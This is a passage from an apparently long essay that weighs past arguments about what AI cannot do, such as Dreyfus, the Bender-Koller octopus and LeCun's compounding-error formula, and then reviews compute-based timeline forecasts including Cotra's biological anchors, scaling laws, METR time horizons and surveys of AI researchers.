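In *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, McCarthy answered that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a "heuristic" in AI usually meant a device for reducing it. Chess programs, for instance, can skip any line that a sensible opponent would never allow. In the best case, this cuts the number of lines from 1.8 billion to about 86,000 without changing the chosen move. McCarthy admitted that some colleagues had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics. He also lost a £250 bet on better chess programs by 1978.

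Lighthill's broad timing claim was correct, since nobody had built such a general system by 2000. His report may have contributed to this in Britain, where the academic establishment lost confidence in AI for almost a decade, but laboratories elsewhere kept working and did not build one either. His narrower judgement about handwriting did worse, because in the 1990s banks began to read cheques with neural networks that Yann LeCun and his colleagues had developed at Bell Labs.

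Lighthill was right that exhaustive search is hopeless, but wrong that the knowledge needed to avoid it must come from people. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind gave its program AlphaZero only the rules of chess and let it play against itself. It beat the strongest conventional program while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions per second, because its network had learned which moves were worth examining. Lighthill had noted the expert view that learning programs were not applicable to chess "at present", and that view was correct in 1972.

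### Dreyfus and the methods of his time

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Hubert Dreyfus pointed to a pattern of failed promises and also made a theoretical argument. He argued that people see what matters in a situation without checking everything in it, and cope with ambiguity without first listing every possible meaning. The programs of the day manipulated explicit symbols by explicit rules, and he concluded that adding more rules would not give them these abilities.

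Muehlhauser expected to agree with those who thought Dreyfus was misinformed, but after reading Dreyfus's report he judged it largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, and for roughly the right reasons. AI researchers barely responded to Dreyfus, and when they did, they often misrepresented him. His sloppy wording was partly to blame, since he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant one programmed with the methods of the time.

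Read literally, his claim was wrong about many of the skills he discussed, because neural networks running on digital computers now perform them. On the narrower reading, it held up for decades. The Cyc project, for example, began writing down common sense as explicit rules in 1984 and never achieved general intelligence that way.

When neural networks revived, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart wrote in a 1988 essay for *Daedalus* that networks escaped some of the old objections, but that a network might need something like a human body and human needs to generalise as people do. Language models have neither, so someone who accepts this view can say that they still lack what Dreyfus cared about. But they generalise well enough to do much of the language work that he thought the older programs could not do, so a body seems less necessary for that work than he supposed.

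### An octopus on the telegraph line

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller asked whether a machine can learn what language means from text alone. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the statistical patterns of the messages so well that it can cut the cable and pose as one of the two people. Then the other person reports that a bear is attacking her and asks how to defend herself with sticks. Bender and Koller thought the octopus couldn't help her, because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

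They defined meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. They concluded that a system trained only on expressions cannot learn this relation, because it has access to only one side of it. They also put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got nonsense.

Its successor, GPT-3, came out in the same year as their paper and gave some sensible advice about the bear in informal tests. Current models do so routinely. There is also evidence that a model can learn about a world it has never observed. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and altering this activity changed the network's next moves to fit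 the altered board.

Two claims are tangled together in the octopus story. If meaning is by definition a link to something outside text, then a text-only system lacks it however well it performs, and no experiment could show otherwise. The prediction that the octopus would fail in an emergency needs a further premise, that text doesn't carry enough information about bears and sticks to support useful advice. Experience has refuted that premise, at least for ordinary bears and sticks. (Two castaways' messages are also a tiny sample compared with the text on the internet, so the octopus itself might well have failed.)

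Bender maintains her position in *The AI Con* (2025), where she and Alex Hanna argue that readers supply the meaning of fluent text themselves and mistake it for the machine's. But most leading models now also learn from images, human ratings and running computer code, so they no longer fit the argument's premise that models learn from text alone. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) gives sceptics newer evidence. Vafa and colleagues trained a network that predicted the paths of planets accurately, but when they trained it further to predict the forces, it produced nonsense instead of Newton's law of gravity. A system can evidently learn enough about a world to predict it without learning the laws a physicist would look for.

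### Errors that compound

Language models write one *token*, a word or part of a word, at a time. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that this dooms them. Suppose that each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of *n* tokens is still correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With *e* = 1%, this probability falls to 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. LeCun accepted that better training could reduce *e*, but thought only a different design could remove the problem.

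The formula is correct if errors are independent and never corrected, and the second assumption matters more. If a system notices and repairs 99 of every 100 errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from 1% to 0.01%, and the chance of success after 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 90%. The formula also sets no fixed limit on the number of steps, because halving *e* roughly doubles how many a model can complete at a given success rate.

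Models now correct themselves. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model rewarded only for correct final answers and proper formatting began to review and revise its own reasoning. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, with 20 discs. This takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong one would have spoiled the result. They split the task into single moves, asked for several answers to each and chose between them by vote. They also gave the models the strategy, so the result is evidence about reliable execution, not planning. The measured time horizons of AI models also kept growing, which would be strange if errors compounded at a fixed rate.

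LeCun's formula assumes that errors are independent, so it can also underestimate how often models fail. Sinha and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that models make more mistakes once their context contains their own earlier ones. Models that reason at length before answering largely avoided this effect.

LeCun also holds a wider position that doesn't depend on the formula: systems trained mainly to predict text lack a model of the physical world and cannot plan by predicting the results of their actions. He left Meta in 2025 to start a company that builds such models. A million correct moves in a puzzle count against the claim that a machine which writes one token at a time must soon go wrong, but they don't refute this wider position.

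### A proof that learning is intractable

Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) gave the most formal recent argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They describe human behaviour as a probability distribution over situations and the responses that people might give. An imaginary engineer can draw examples from this distribution and use any learning method to find a program of limited size that responds as a person might, noticeably more often than chance. The paper's theorem is that no method can do this efficiently in general, unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. The time needed would grow unmanageably as the situations became more complex. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that nobody will get human-like AI this way in practice, and that existing systems are at best "decoys".

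Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, objects that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the data. A method that works in general must also handle data that looks like random noise, such as the output of a good cipher. Human behaviour is full of regularities, and the proof doesn't establish that learning it is one of the hard cases. Guerzhoy argues that anyone repairing the proof would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the kinds of pattern that a particular learning system finds easily.

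Computer scientists are familiar with this gap between the general problem and the actual one. Finding the shortest tour of many cities is intractable in the same sense, yet by 2006 mathematicians had found a tour of 85,900 points and proved it was the shortest. The theorem's low bar is also a problem for its defenders, because language models already predict what people write far better than chance. Defenders can answer that writing is a small part of human behaviour, and that imitating it differs from having the abilities behind it. These are fair points, but they don't follow from the theorem.

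One might also object that the proof would rule out human intelligence. Muehlhauser makes this objection to the librarian Mortimer Taube, who argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, excludes machine intelligence. If a brain can be intelligent without violating the theorem, a machine presumably can too. The objection is weaker against van Rooij and colleagues, because they claim only that human-like systems are too hard to find by learning from examples, not that they can't exist, and evolution had billions of years to produce humans.

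### From theorem to machine

The mathematics in these arguments has held up. Nobody disputes Minsky and Papert's theorems, the growth in combinations that Lighthill described, or LeCun's formula given its assumptions, and Guerzhoy's objection to van Rooij and colleagues concerns what their theorem applies to. The conclusions drawn about real machines have been wrong much more often. They failed for Bar-Hillel's "imaginable" programs, neural networks with several layers, Dreyfus's digital computers, the octopus's advice and, so far, compounding errors. The clear success is Lighthill's claim about timing, which he limited to the twentieth century. Nobody has yet built the human-like AI that van Rooij and colleagues consider out of reach, so that case remains open.

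When these arguments failed, it was usually because engineers changed something that the critic had treated as fixed. They added a layer, let the machine learn what nobody could write down, or let it check its work. To rule out a capability, an argument must cover all such changes. Alan Turing's 1936 proof does, because it applies to anything a computer can run. It shows that no program can decide, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop.

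These seven arguments are not a fair sample, because people rarely argue about impossibility proofs that hold, such as Turing's theorem. The older arguments were also useful for a long time. A funder who believed Bar-Hillel in 1960 would have been right about fully automatic translation for about fifty years, and could have paid for the tools he recommended for human translators. Reading *Perceptrons* as a case against all neural networks, however, would have misled a funder within twenty years.

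## Forecasts computed from hardware, the brain and scaling laws

While some theorists argued about what machines could never do, others tried to calculate when machines would match people. Most of them estimated how much computation human-level AI would need and how fast the available computation was growing, then worked out when supply would catch up. If AI needs an amount *R*, engineers can now supply *C*, and the supply grows by a factor *g* every year, the wait in years is

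$$t = \frac{\log(R/C)}{\log g}$$

Because the method uses logarithms, mistakes about *R* change the forecast fairly little. If the supply doubles every year, an estimate of *R* that is a thousand times too high makes the forecast only ten years too late. A mistake about *g* usually matters more, because it stretches or shrinks the whole wait. The method also assumes that computation is the bottleneck, so that once engineers have enough of it, they will soon work out how to use it.

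### Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg

In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina's, because he knew how much computing a robot needed to do similar work, such as detecting edges and motion. He put the retina at about 10<sup>9</sup> operations per second and judged the whole brain to be 10,000 times as powerful, which gave 10<sup>13</sup>. From the trend in computer prices, he concluded that a machine of that speed would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030.

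Moravec's hardware forecast was good, and even a little cautious. In 2003 Virginia Tech built a supercomputer out of 1,100 Apple computers for about $5 million, and it passed 10<sup>13</sup> operations per second. By 2017 a $700 graphics card could do the same. But nobody had built a machine with human-level intelligence by 2010. According to Scott Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks Moravec went wrong because he ignored training. A computer as fast as a brain could run a brain-like program if somebody already had one. But it might need thirty years, or about 10<sup>22</sup> operations on Moravec's figures, to learn what a person learns in that time.

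The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher estimate in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He multiplied 10<sup>11</sup> neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, to get 2 × 10<sup>16</sup> calculations per second. He expected a personal computer to reach this by about 2020 and a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029. His hardware forecast was too optimistic, since a $700 graphics card in 2020 did about 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> ordinary operations per second, several hundred times too few. The Turing-test forecast looks much better, because language models have already passed Turing's five-minute version. However, Kurzweil's bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, which runs until 2029, is on a much harder version in which each judge interviews each candidate for two hours.

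Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, reasoned from the growth of computing and data, partly under Kurzweil's influence. In a blog post at the end of 2011, he kept his earlier forecast for human-level AI, a probability distribution with its peak at 2025 and its mean at 2028. In a 2023 interview he still gave a 50% chance by 2028. The peak year has passed without human-level AI, but a forecast this spread out can't be proved wrong until its later years have passed too. It now looks far more reasonable than it would have looked to most AI researchers in 2011. It is hard to classify as either a first-principles forecast or expert judgement, because Legg was both extrapolating from hardware and building AI.

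### The biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed forecast of this kind in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. TAI stands for *transformative AI*, which she defined as software whose impact on the world is at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Because the definition is based on impact, AI could meet it without matching people at everything.

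Nobody knows how much computation it takes to train such a system, so Cotra used six estimates drawn from biology, called *anchors*. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) explains how she calculated each one and gives the medians below. All six estimates are for training with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What the estimate starts from | Median FLOP | Cotra's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One human brain from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
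| Short horizon | A neural network as powerful as a brain, with feedback every second to every 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 20% |
| Genome | The same power, but only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
| Medium horizon | As for short, with feedback every 17 minutes to every 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Long horizon | As for short, with feedback every 12 days to every 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 15% |
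| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

(Epoch AI's guide swaps the weights for the short and long horizons.) Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six estimates were far too low.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. Cotra's median estimate for the brain was 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and 32 years is about 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, so a brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP by age 32. She raised this by a factor of about 10,000, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. She also noted that DeepMind had used about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the computer game StarCraft II. AlphaStar was clearly not close to transformative AI, as it should have been if 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP were enough.

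For the three horizon anchors, Cotra multiplied three numbers. The first is the computation that the network performs in the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second, which she put at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP. The second is the number of training examples, about 10<sup>13</sup>, which she extrapolated from existing neural networks. The third is the *effective horizon length*, *H*, roughly how many seconds of data the network needs before anyone can tell whether a small change has improved it:

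$$\text{training FLOP} \approx 10^{16} \times 10^{13} \times H = 10^{29} H$$

A system that predicts the next word gets feedback almost at once, while one that learns to run research projects might wait months. With a horizon *H* of nine hours, in the middle of the medium range, the product is about 3 × 10<sup>33</sup>. Cotra's median for that anchor is ten times higher, probably because she combined whole ranges of values and not just their midpoints. She regarded *H*, which could be anything from one second to 32 years, as her largest source of uncertainty.

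The training requirement was one of the model's four inputs. The other three determine how soon that requirement can be met, and *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that Cotra represented each as exponential growth that eventually levels off. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with spending then doubling every two years up to a limit of 1% of the largest country's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years, up to a total reduction of one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor.

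Cotra estimated an 8% chance that somebody could afford the necessary training run by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

### Why the median came so late

In 2020 OpenAI trained GPT-3, then the most advanced language model, with about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. A typical anchor is around 10<sup>35</sup>, so the gap was about 12 orders of magnitude. The relevant growth rate is that of effective compute, which counts better algorithms as well as bigger computers. In a second essay, Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander says that Cotra expected it to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, whereas later data suggest 10.7. The simple sum is then

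$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} 3.6} \approx 22 \text{ years}, \qquad \frac{12}{\log_{10} 10.7} \approx 12 \text{ years}$$

Starting from 2020, the gap closes in about 2042 at the slower rate and 2032 at the faster one. Cotra's median was ten years later than the slower-rate estimate, mainly because growth slows down in her model.

For the medium-horizon anchor, effective compute grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year from 2025, or tenfold every 2.4 years. Falling computation prices contribute a factor of 1.32 a year, higher spending 1.41, and better algorithms another 1.41. In the early 2040s, spending reaches its limit and can then grow only with GDP, at 3% a year. At about the same time, algorithms reach the maximum saving that Cotra allowed for this anchor, three orders of magnitude. Falling prices and the 3% growth in spending then raise effective compute by a factor of only about 1.36 a year.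 Effective compute has by then reached roughly 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP, and the last tenfold increase takes more than seven years, which brings the date to about 2050. The 10% probability that Cotra reserved for "none of the above" makes the median slightly later.

Her conclusion therefore depended on the growth rates and on two ceilings, the most that a country would spend on AI and the most that algorithms could improve. Both ceilings were judgements, because nobody had measured them.

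### What the retrospectives found

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a model that built on Cotra's and added the effect of AI speeding up AI research. It forecast the automation of the whole economy at around 2040. In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Croxton compared the model's inputs with data that Epoch AI had gathered since. He found that training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithms were becoming about three times as efficient each year. Effective compute was therefore growing about twelvefold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original settings.

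Alexander applied Croxton's comparison to Cotra as well. Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computation, even though she was writing before the boom in data centres. She did not account for companies running their training for longer. Her big mistake was expecting algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, when they improved by about 200%. Over ten years, the first rate makes training 14 times as efficient and the second 59,000 times.

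Cotra had based her estimate mainly on a 2020 study of image recognition by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that a 2019 program could match the leading program of 2012 with 44 times less computation, so the requirement had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to two to three years because researchers had been working directly on that test, whereas nobody could yet work directly on reducing the computation needed for transformative AI. Her argument was sensible, but the adjustment was in the wrong direction. According to Alexander, later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious gains. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this input than on any other.

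Later estimates are much faster. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lists one centred on nine months and another, for language models, of about eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct check, which takes the first model to reach a given level of ability and looks for later models that reached it with less computation. These numbers are still rough. *GATE* acknowledges that effective compute is a simplification, since a new algorithm may help a lot with one task and hardly at all with another.

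This one input accounts for most of the error in the simple sum. If Cotra's 3.6 included a factor of 1.3 for algorithms, replacing that with 3.0 raises the total to 8.3, and the 12 orders of magnitude take 13 years. Correcting everything else as well saves only about one more year. (The 3.6 itself needs some care, because Alexander also gives it as the actual growth of computation without better algorithms. At Croxton's figure of 2.5 for Davidson's model, the gap would take 30 years.)

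Croxton's update of Davidson's model moved its forecast from 2040 to 2030. Alexander attributes the 2030 date to Epoch AI's numbers, but in Croxton's account the new growth rates moved the forecast only to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Croxton's assumption that the AI systems of 2024 could already automate 2.5% of AI research, which lowered the computation needed for full automation from 10<sup>36</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>32</sup> FLOP. He admits that this percentage is hard to ground in data. His more pessimistic settings give the mid-2030s, and his most optimistic ones give the end of 2026.

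Nobody has yet been able to check the anchors. Alexander thinks they fit well with how far AI has come and how far it still seems to have to go, but this is an impression that only the arrival of transformative AI could test. The retrospectives show that Cotra underestimated how fast effective compute would grow, but not that 10<sup>35</sup> FLOP is the right target or, therefore, that 2032 is the right date.

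### Whether other people's inputs were better

Cotra was not unusually cautious by the standards of the time. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters predicted several of her model's inputs. When the institute and Rose Hadshar put those predictions into the model and kept Cotra's anchors, its estimate of the chance of affordable transformative AI fell to about 3% by 2030, 20% by 2050 and 61% by 2100.

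At least one of those inputs, the cost of the largest training run, can now be checked. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the superforecasters' median as $35 million for 2024, against Cotra's $1 billion for 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $400 million on training GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. By that estimate, Cotra was too high by a factor of 2.5 and the superforecasters were too low by a factor of 11. Cotra, who had studied the economics of AI, did better on this question than generalists with proven forecasting records, but one question is a very small sample.

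Cotra tested how much her answer depended on her assumptions. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives her most aggressive median as 2040 and her most conservative as 2090. Two years after the report, she moved her own median to 2040, the edge of that range, which she had drawn too narrowly on the early side. Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed to one reason. The model used single values for the falling price of computation and the progress of algorithms, so it left out her uncertainty about them.

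Holden Karnofsky defended the method in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. It has held up better as a bound than as a point forecast. Training one enormous network is a brute-force way to build AI, so AI should arrive roughly by the date when somebody can afford to do that, and sooner if there is a cleverer method. In 2020, Cotra's model gave policymakers a good reason to take seriously the possibility of AI within a few decades. But anyone who took her 8% probability by 2030 as a reason to relax was relying on the part of the model that has held up worst.

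### Yudkowsky's and Nostalgebraist's objections

Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He saw no reason to infer how much computation an AI laboratory needs from the amount used by evolution or a growing brain, because the processes are so different. He also expected researchers to find a new way to build AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. He compared this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 at any price but many people could build in 1920. If existing methods needed until the 2050s, he thought somebody would probably find a better one first.

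Part of his essay is an imaginary dialogue in which Open Philanthropy replies that its model already allows for better algorithms and isn't very sensitive to that input. That reply has held up poorly, since Cotra's largest error turned out to be about algorithms. It could have seemed right because her model limits how much algorithms can improve. If they can save at most three orders of magnitude of compute, faster progress only reaches the limit sooner. At a threefold improvement every year, they would reach it in just over six years. On that measure, progress since 2020 has covered nearly all of the improvement the model allows, and algorithms are still getting better.

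Alexander judges that the new approach Yudkowsky expected has not arrived. The largest change he identifies came around 2024, when companies began letting models reason at length before answering, and he doesn't consider it big enough to count. He credits Yudkowsky with being right that AI would come sooner than the 2050s, but for the wrong reason, because the existing approach paid off faster than expected. This verdict is premature, since transformative AI has not arrived. Only informed opinion about when it will arrive has changed, and that opinion might be wrong. Without transformative AI, the anchors and Yudkowsky's scepticism about them are also untested.

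The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue. If computing keeps getting cheaper for long enough, somebody will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to replay evolution. Events have neither confirmed nor refuted the objection. Most of the growth in training computation since 2020 came from higher spending, so a slowdown in chip progress would have had little effect so far.

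Nostalgebraist's more general complaint was that a complicated model can depend on one or two numbers its maker gave little thought to, and he briefly mentioned the forecast for algorithms as an example. That was the best criticism anyone made at the time. Cotra had devoted most of a report of well over 150 pages to the anchors, but Alexander found that dropping all of them except a human brain with a horizon of hours to days would barely change the date.

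### Scaling laws

Some forecasters have tried to do without the brain and start from measurements of AI models. When engineers train a language model, they measure its *loss*, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that actually come next. A loss of 2 means that it typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14% (e<sup>−2</sup>). In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

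$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network), and *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. The first term is the unpredictability of language, which no model can remove. The other two shrink as the model and its training data grow. Training takes about 6*ND* FLOP.

Engineers can use this formula to decide how to divide a computing budget between model size and training text. DeepMind had trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, using about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, and 1.94 for a model a quarter of the size trained on almost five times as much text, which takes nearly the same computation. Hoffmann and colleagues built this second model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on almost every test. Researchers at Epoch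 AI later found mistakes in the formula's fitted constants, but their corrected version also favours Chinchilla. In 2023 OpenAI reported one of the most precise forecasts in AI, an accurate prediction of GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

But the formula predicts only a model's loss, and people buy models for what they can do. Chinchilla's loss was 0.05 lower than Gopher's, and no one could have predicted from this difference that it would correctly answer 67.5% of the questions in a broad academic test, compared with Gopher's 60%. OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's programming results, but it wrote that other abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, models had been getting worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

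Compounding errors explain some of these surprises. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, raising a model's reliability per step from 80% to 99% raises its success rate from about 1% to 82%. Steady improvement in each step can therefore look like a sudden new ability. A forecaster who knew how many steps a task had, and how reliability depended on loss, could predict the jump, but nobody knows either of these for most valuable work.

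Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed what they called the Direct Approach in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it as a way to put an upper bound on the computation needed without reference to biology. The approach assumes that if a judge can't distinguish a system's long texts from an expert's, the system could do the expert's written work. The system's loss above the 1.69 minimum determines how much text an ideal judge needs to tell them apart. For Chinchilla this excess is about 0.25 per token, and odds of 100 to 1 require evidence of ln 100 ≈ 4.6, so the judge needs about 19 tokens.

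Suppose the system must write well enough that an ideal judge would need 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a scientific paper, to tell its text from a human's. The excess must then fall to 0.00046, which takes about 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP if the formula holds that far. But if human judges need fifty times as much text as an ideal judge, the requirement drops to about 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP. This one guess about human judges changes the estimate by 11 orders of magnitude, nearly as much as the choice between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. Barnett and Besiroglu's method doesn't rely on estimates of the brain, but they still had to guess how well the system must perform.

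### The scaling hypothesis

In May 2020, the month OpenAI published GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen set out the *scaling hypothesis*. It holds that simple neural networks will develop increasingly general abilities as engineers add computation and data, without any further breakthrough in theory. This is a route claim with some historical support. *GATE* quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation prove most effective in the end, by a large margin.

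Many experts doubted the scaling hypothesis. Yann LeCun wrote in 2020 that building intelligent machines by scaling up language models was like trying to reach the moon with high-altitude aeroplanes. In a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, only 17% agreed that scaling up existing techniques could solve practically any important problem in their field, given the computation and data that might exist this century. Respondents had expected 47% of their colleagues to agree. According to a summary of that year's tournament by the Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar, one team wrote that the hypothesis had gained ground and made early dates more credible, while members of another called current research a dead end for AGI.

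The hypothesis has done better than these experts expected. Since 2020, larger models with more training have learned to write working programs, solve difficult mathematics and carry out long tasks, while the basic design of the network has changed little. The strongest form of the hypothesis, that scale is enough for human-level AI, is still open. Even after these gains, 76% of respondents to a 2025 survey of specialists by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Besides enlarging the models, companies have added training by trial and error and taught models to reason before answering. The verdict on the hypothesis depends partly on whether one counts these as new ideas or as new ways to use computation.

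### Testing a trend in time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures something closer to useful work. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), its researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same ones. They then fitted a curve to each model's results. If a task takes a person time *t*, the model's chance of success is

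$$P = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, since *P* is one half when *t* = *h*, and *b* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes.

The paper relates this measure to Cotra's effective horizon length, and Alexander credits her with introducing the idea, but the two quantities are different. Cotra's concerns how much data a system needs to get useful feedback during training, while METR's concerns how long a job the finished system can do.

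In early 2025, anyone could apply the seven-month doubling time to this horizon and make a forecast that has since come due. From February 2025 to March 2026 is 13 months, so a 60-minute horizon should have grown to

$$60 \times 2^{13/7} \approx 217 \text{ minutes}$$

or 3.6 hours. METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours, with a wide range of uncertainty. METR (2026) adds, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. Even so, the forecast was too low by a factor of at least four if one takes the reported figure at face value. Reaching 16 hours in 13 months takes four doublings, or one every three and a quarter months.

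METR's researchers had noticed in 2025 that the most recent models were improving faster, at closer to one doubling every four months. That rate gives a forecast of 9.5 hours, which is still too low but much closer. Forecasters could not tell from the data whether to use six years of slower growth or one year of faster growth. Longer series are usually safer because they contain less noise, but here the shorter one would have given a better forecast.

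### Where the fitted trends end

To turn a fitted trend into a date for human-level AI, a forecaster also has to answer two questions that can't be answered from the trend.

One question is whether the causes of the growth in time horizons will last. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that horizons depend on computation and algorithms, and that researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take computation. If so, halving the growth rate of computation eventually halves the growth rate of horizons. A doubling time of seven months would become 14, and the predicted wait for any given horizon would double too. The paper tests part of this theory by comparing models of different sizes within two families. It notes that people dispute the assumption about experiments, because that assumption rules out AI speeding up research without more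 computers.

Such a slowdown is quite likely at some point. Croxton estimates that training computation can keep growing at its recent pace only until about 2030, after which a company would need to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres for a single generation of models. He expects energy to become a serious obstacle at around 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP and data at around 10<sup>30</sup>. All of Cotra's anchors except the lifetime one lie above both limits, although better algorithms would reduce the computation needed.

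The forecast also depends on how high the measured quantity has to go. METR's trend can be used to estimate when a model might complete a month-long software task half the time, but not whether that task length or success rate is enough to replace a researcher. According to Alexander, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months before it could seriously speed up its own development. Going from two weeks to three months would take less than a year if the horizon doubled every four months, but about three years if it doubled every 14 months.

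## Surveys of AI researchers

Forecasters who extrapolate a trend still have to guess how far it must go before AI can replace a researcher. Another approach, in use for more than fifty years, is to ask researchers when they expect human-level AI. In 1972, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists, and about 59% expected human-level AI within 50 years.

Those 50 years ended in 2022, so the majority expected it too early. The other respondents can't be proved wrong yet. Even so, the group was much more cautious than Simon and Minsky had been a few years earlier, which supports the suspicion that the predictions published at the time came mostly from optimists.

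By January 2015, AI Impacts knew of twelve surveys about the timing of human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, found that the median respondent gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. One group they surveyed had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, presumably because they thought the subject was worth discussing.

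### Who answers, and how AI Impacts combines the answers

In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues sought a broader sample. They wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) responded. A second survey in 2022 had about 740 respondents and a 17% response rate. For the third, in October 2023, AI Impacts expanded the sample to six conferences and journals and received 2,778 responses, which it reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024).

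AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, with a summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%). It analysed 1,580 of the replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

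The main question is about *high-level machine intelligence*, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Each respondent gives three points, such as the years by which she sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of this. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve *F<sub>i</sub>*(*t*) to respondent *i*'s points, to estimate the probability she would give for any year *t*, and then averages the curves of all *n* respondents:

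$$\bar F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}F_i(t)$$

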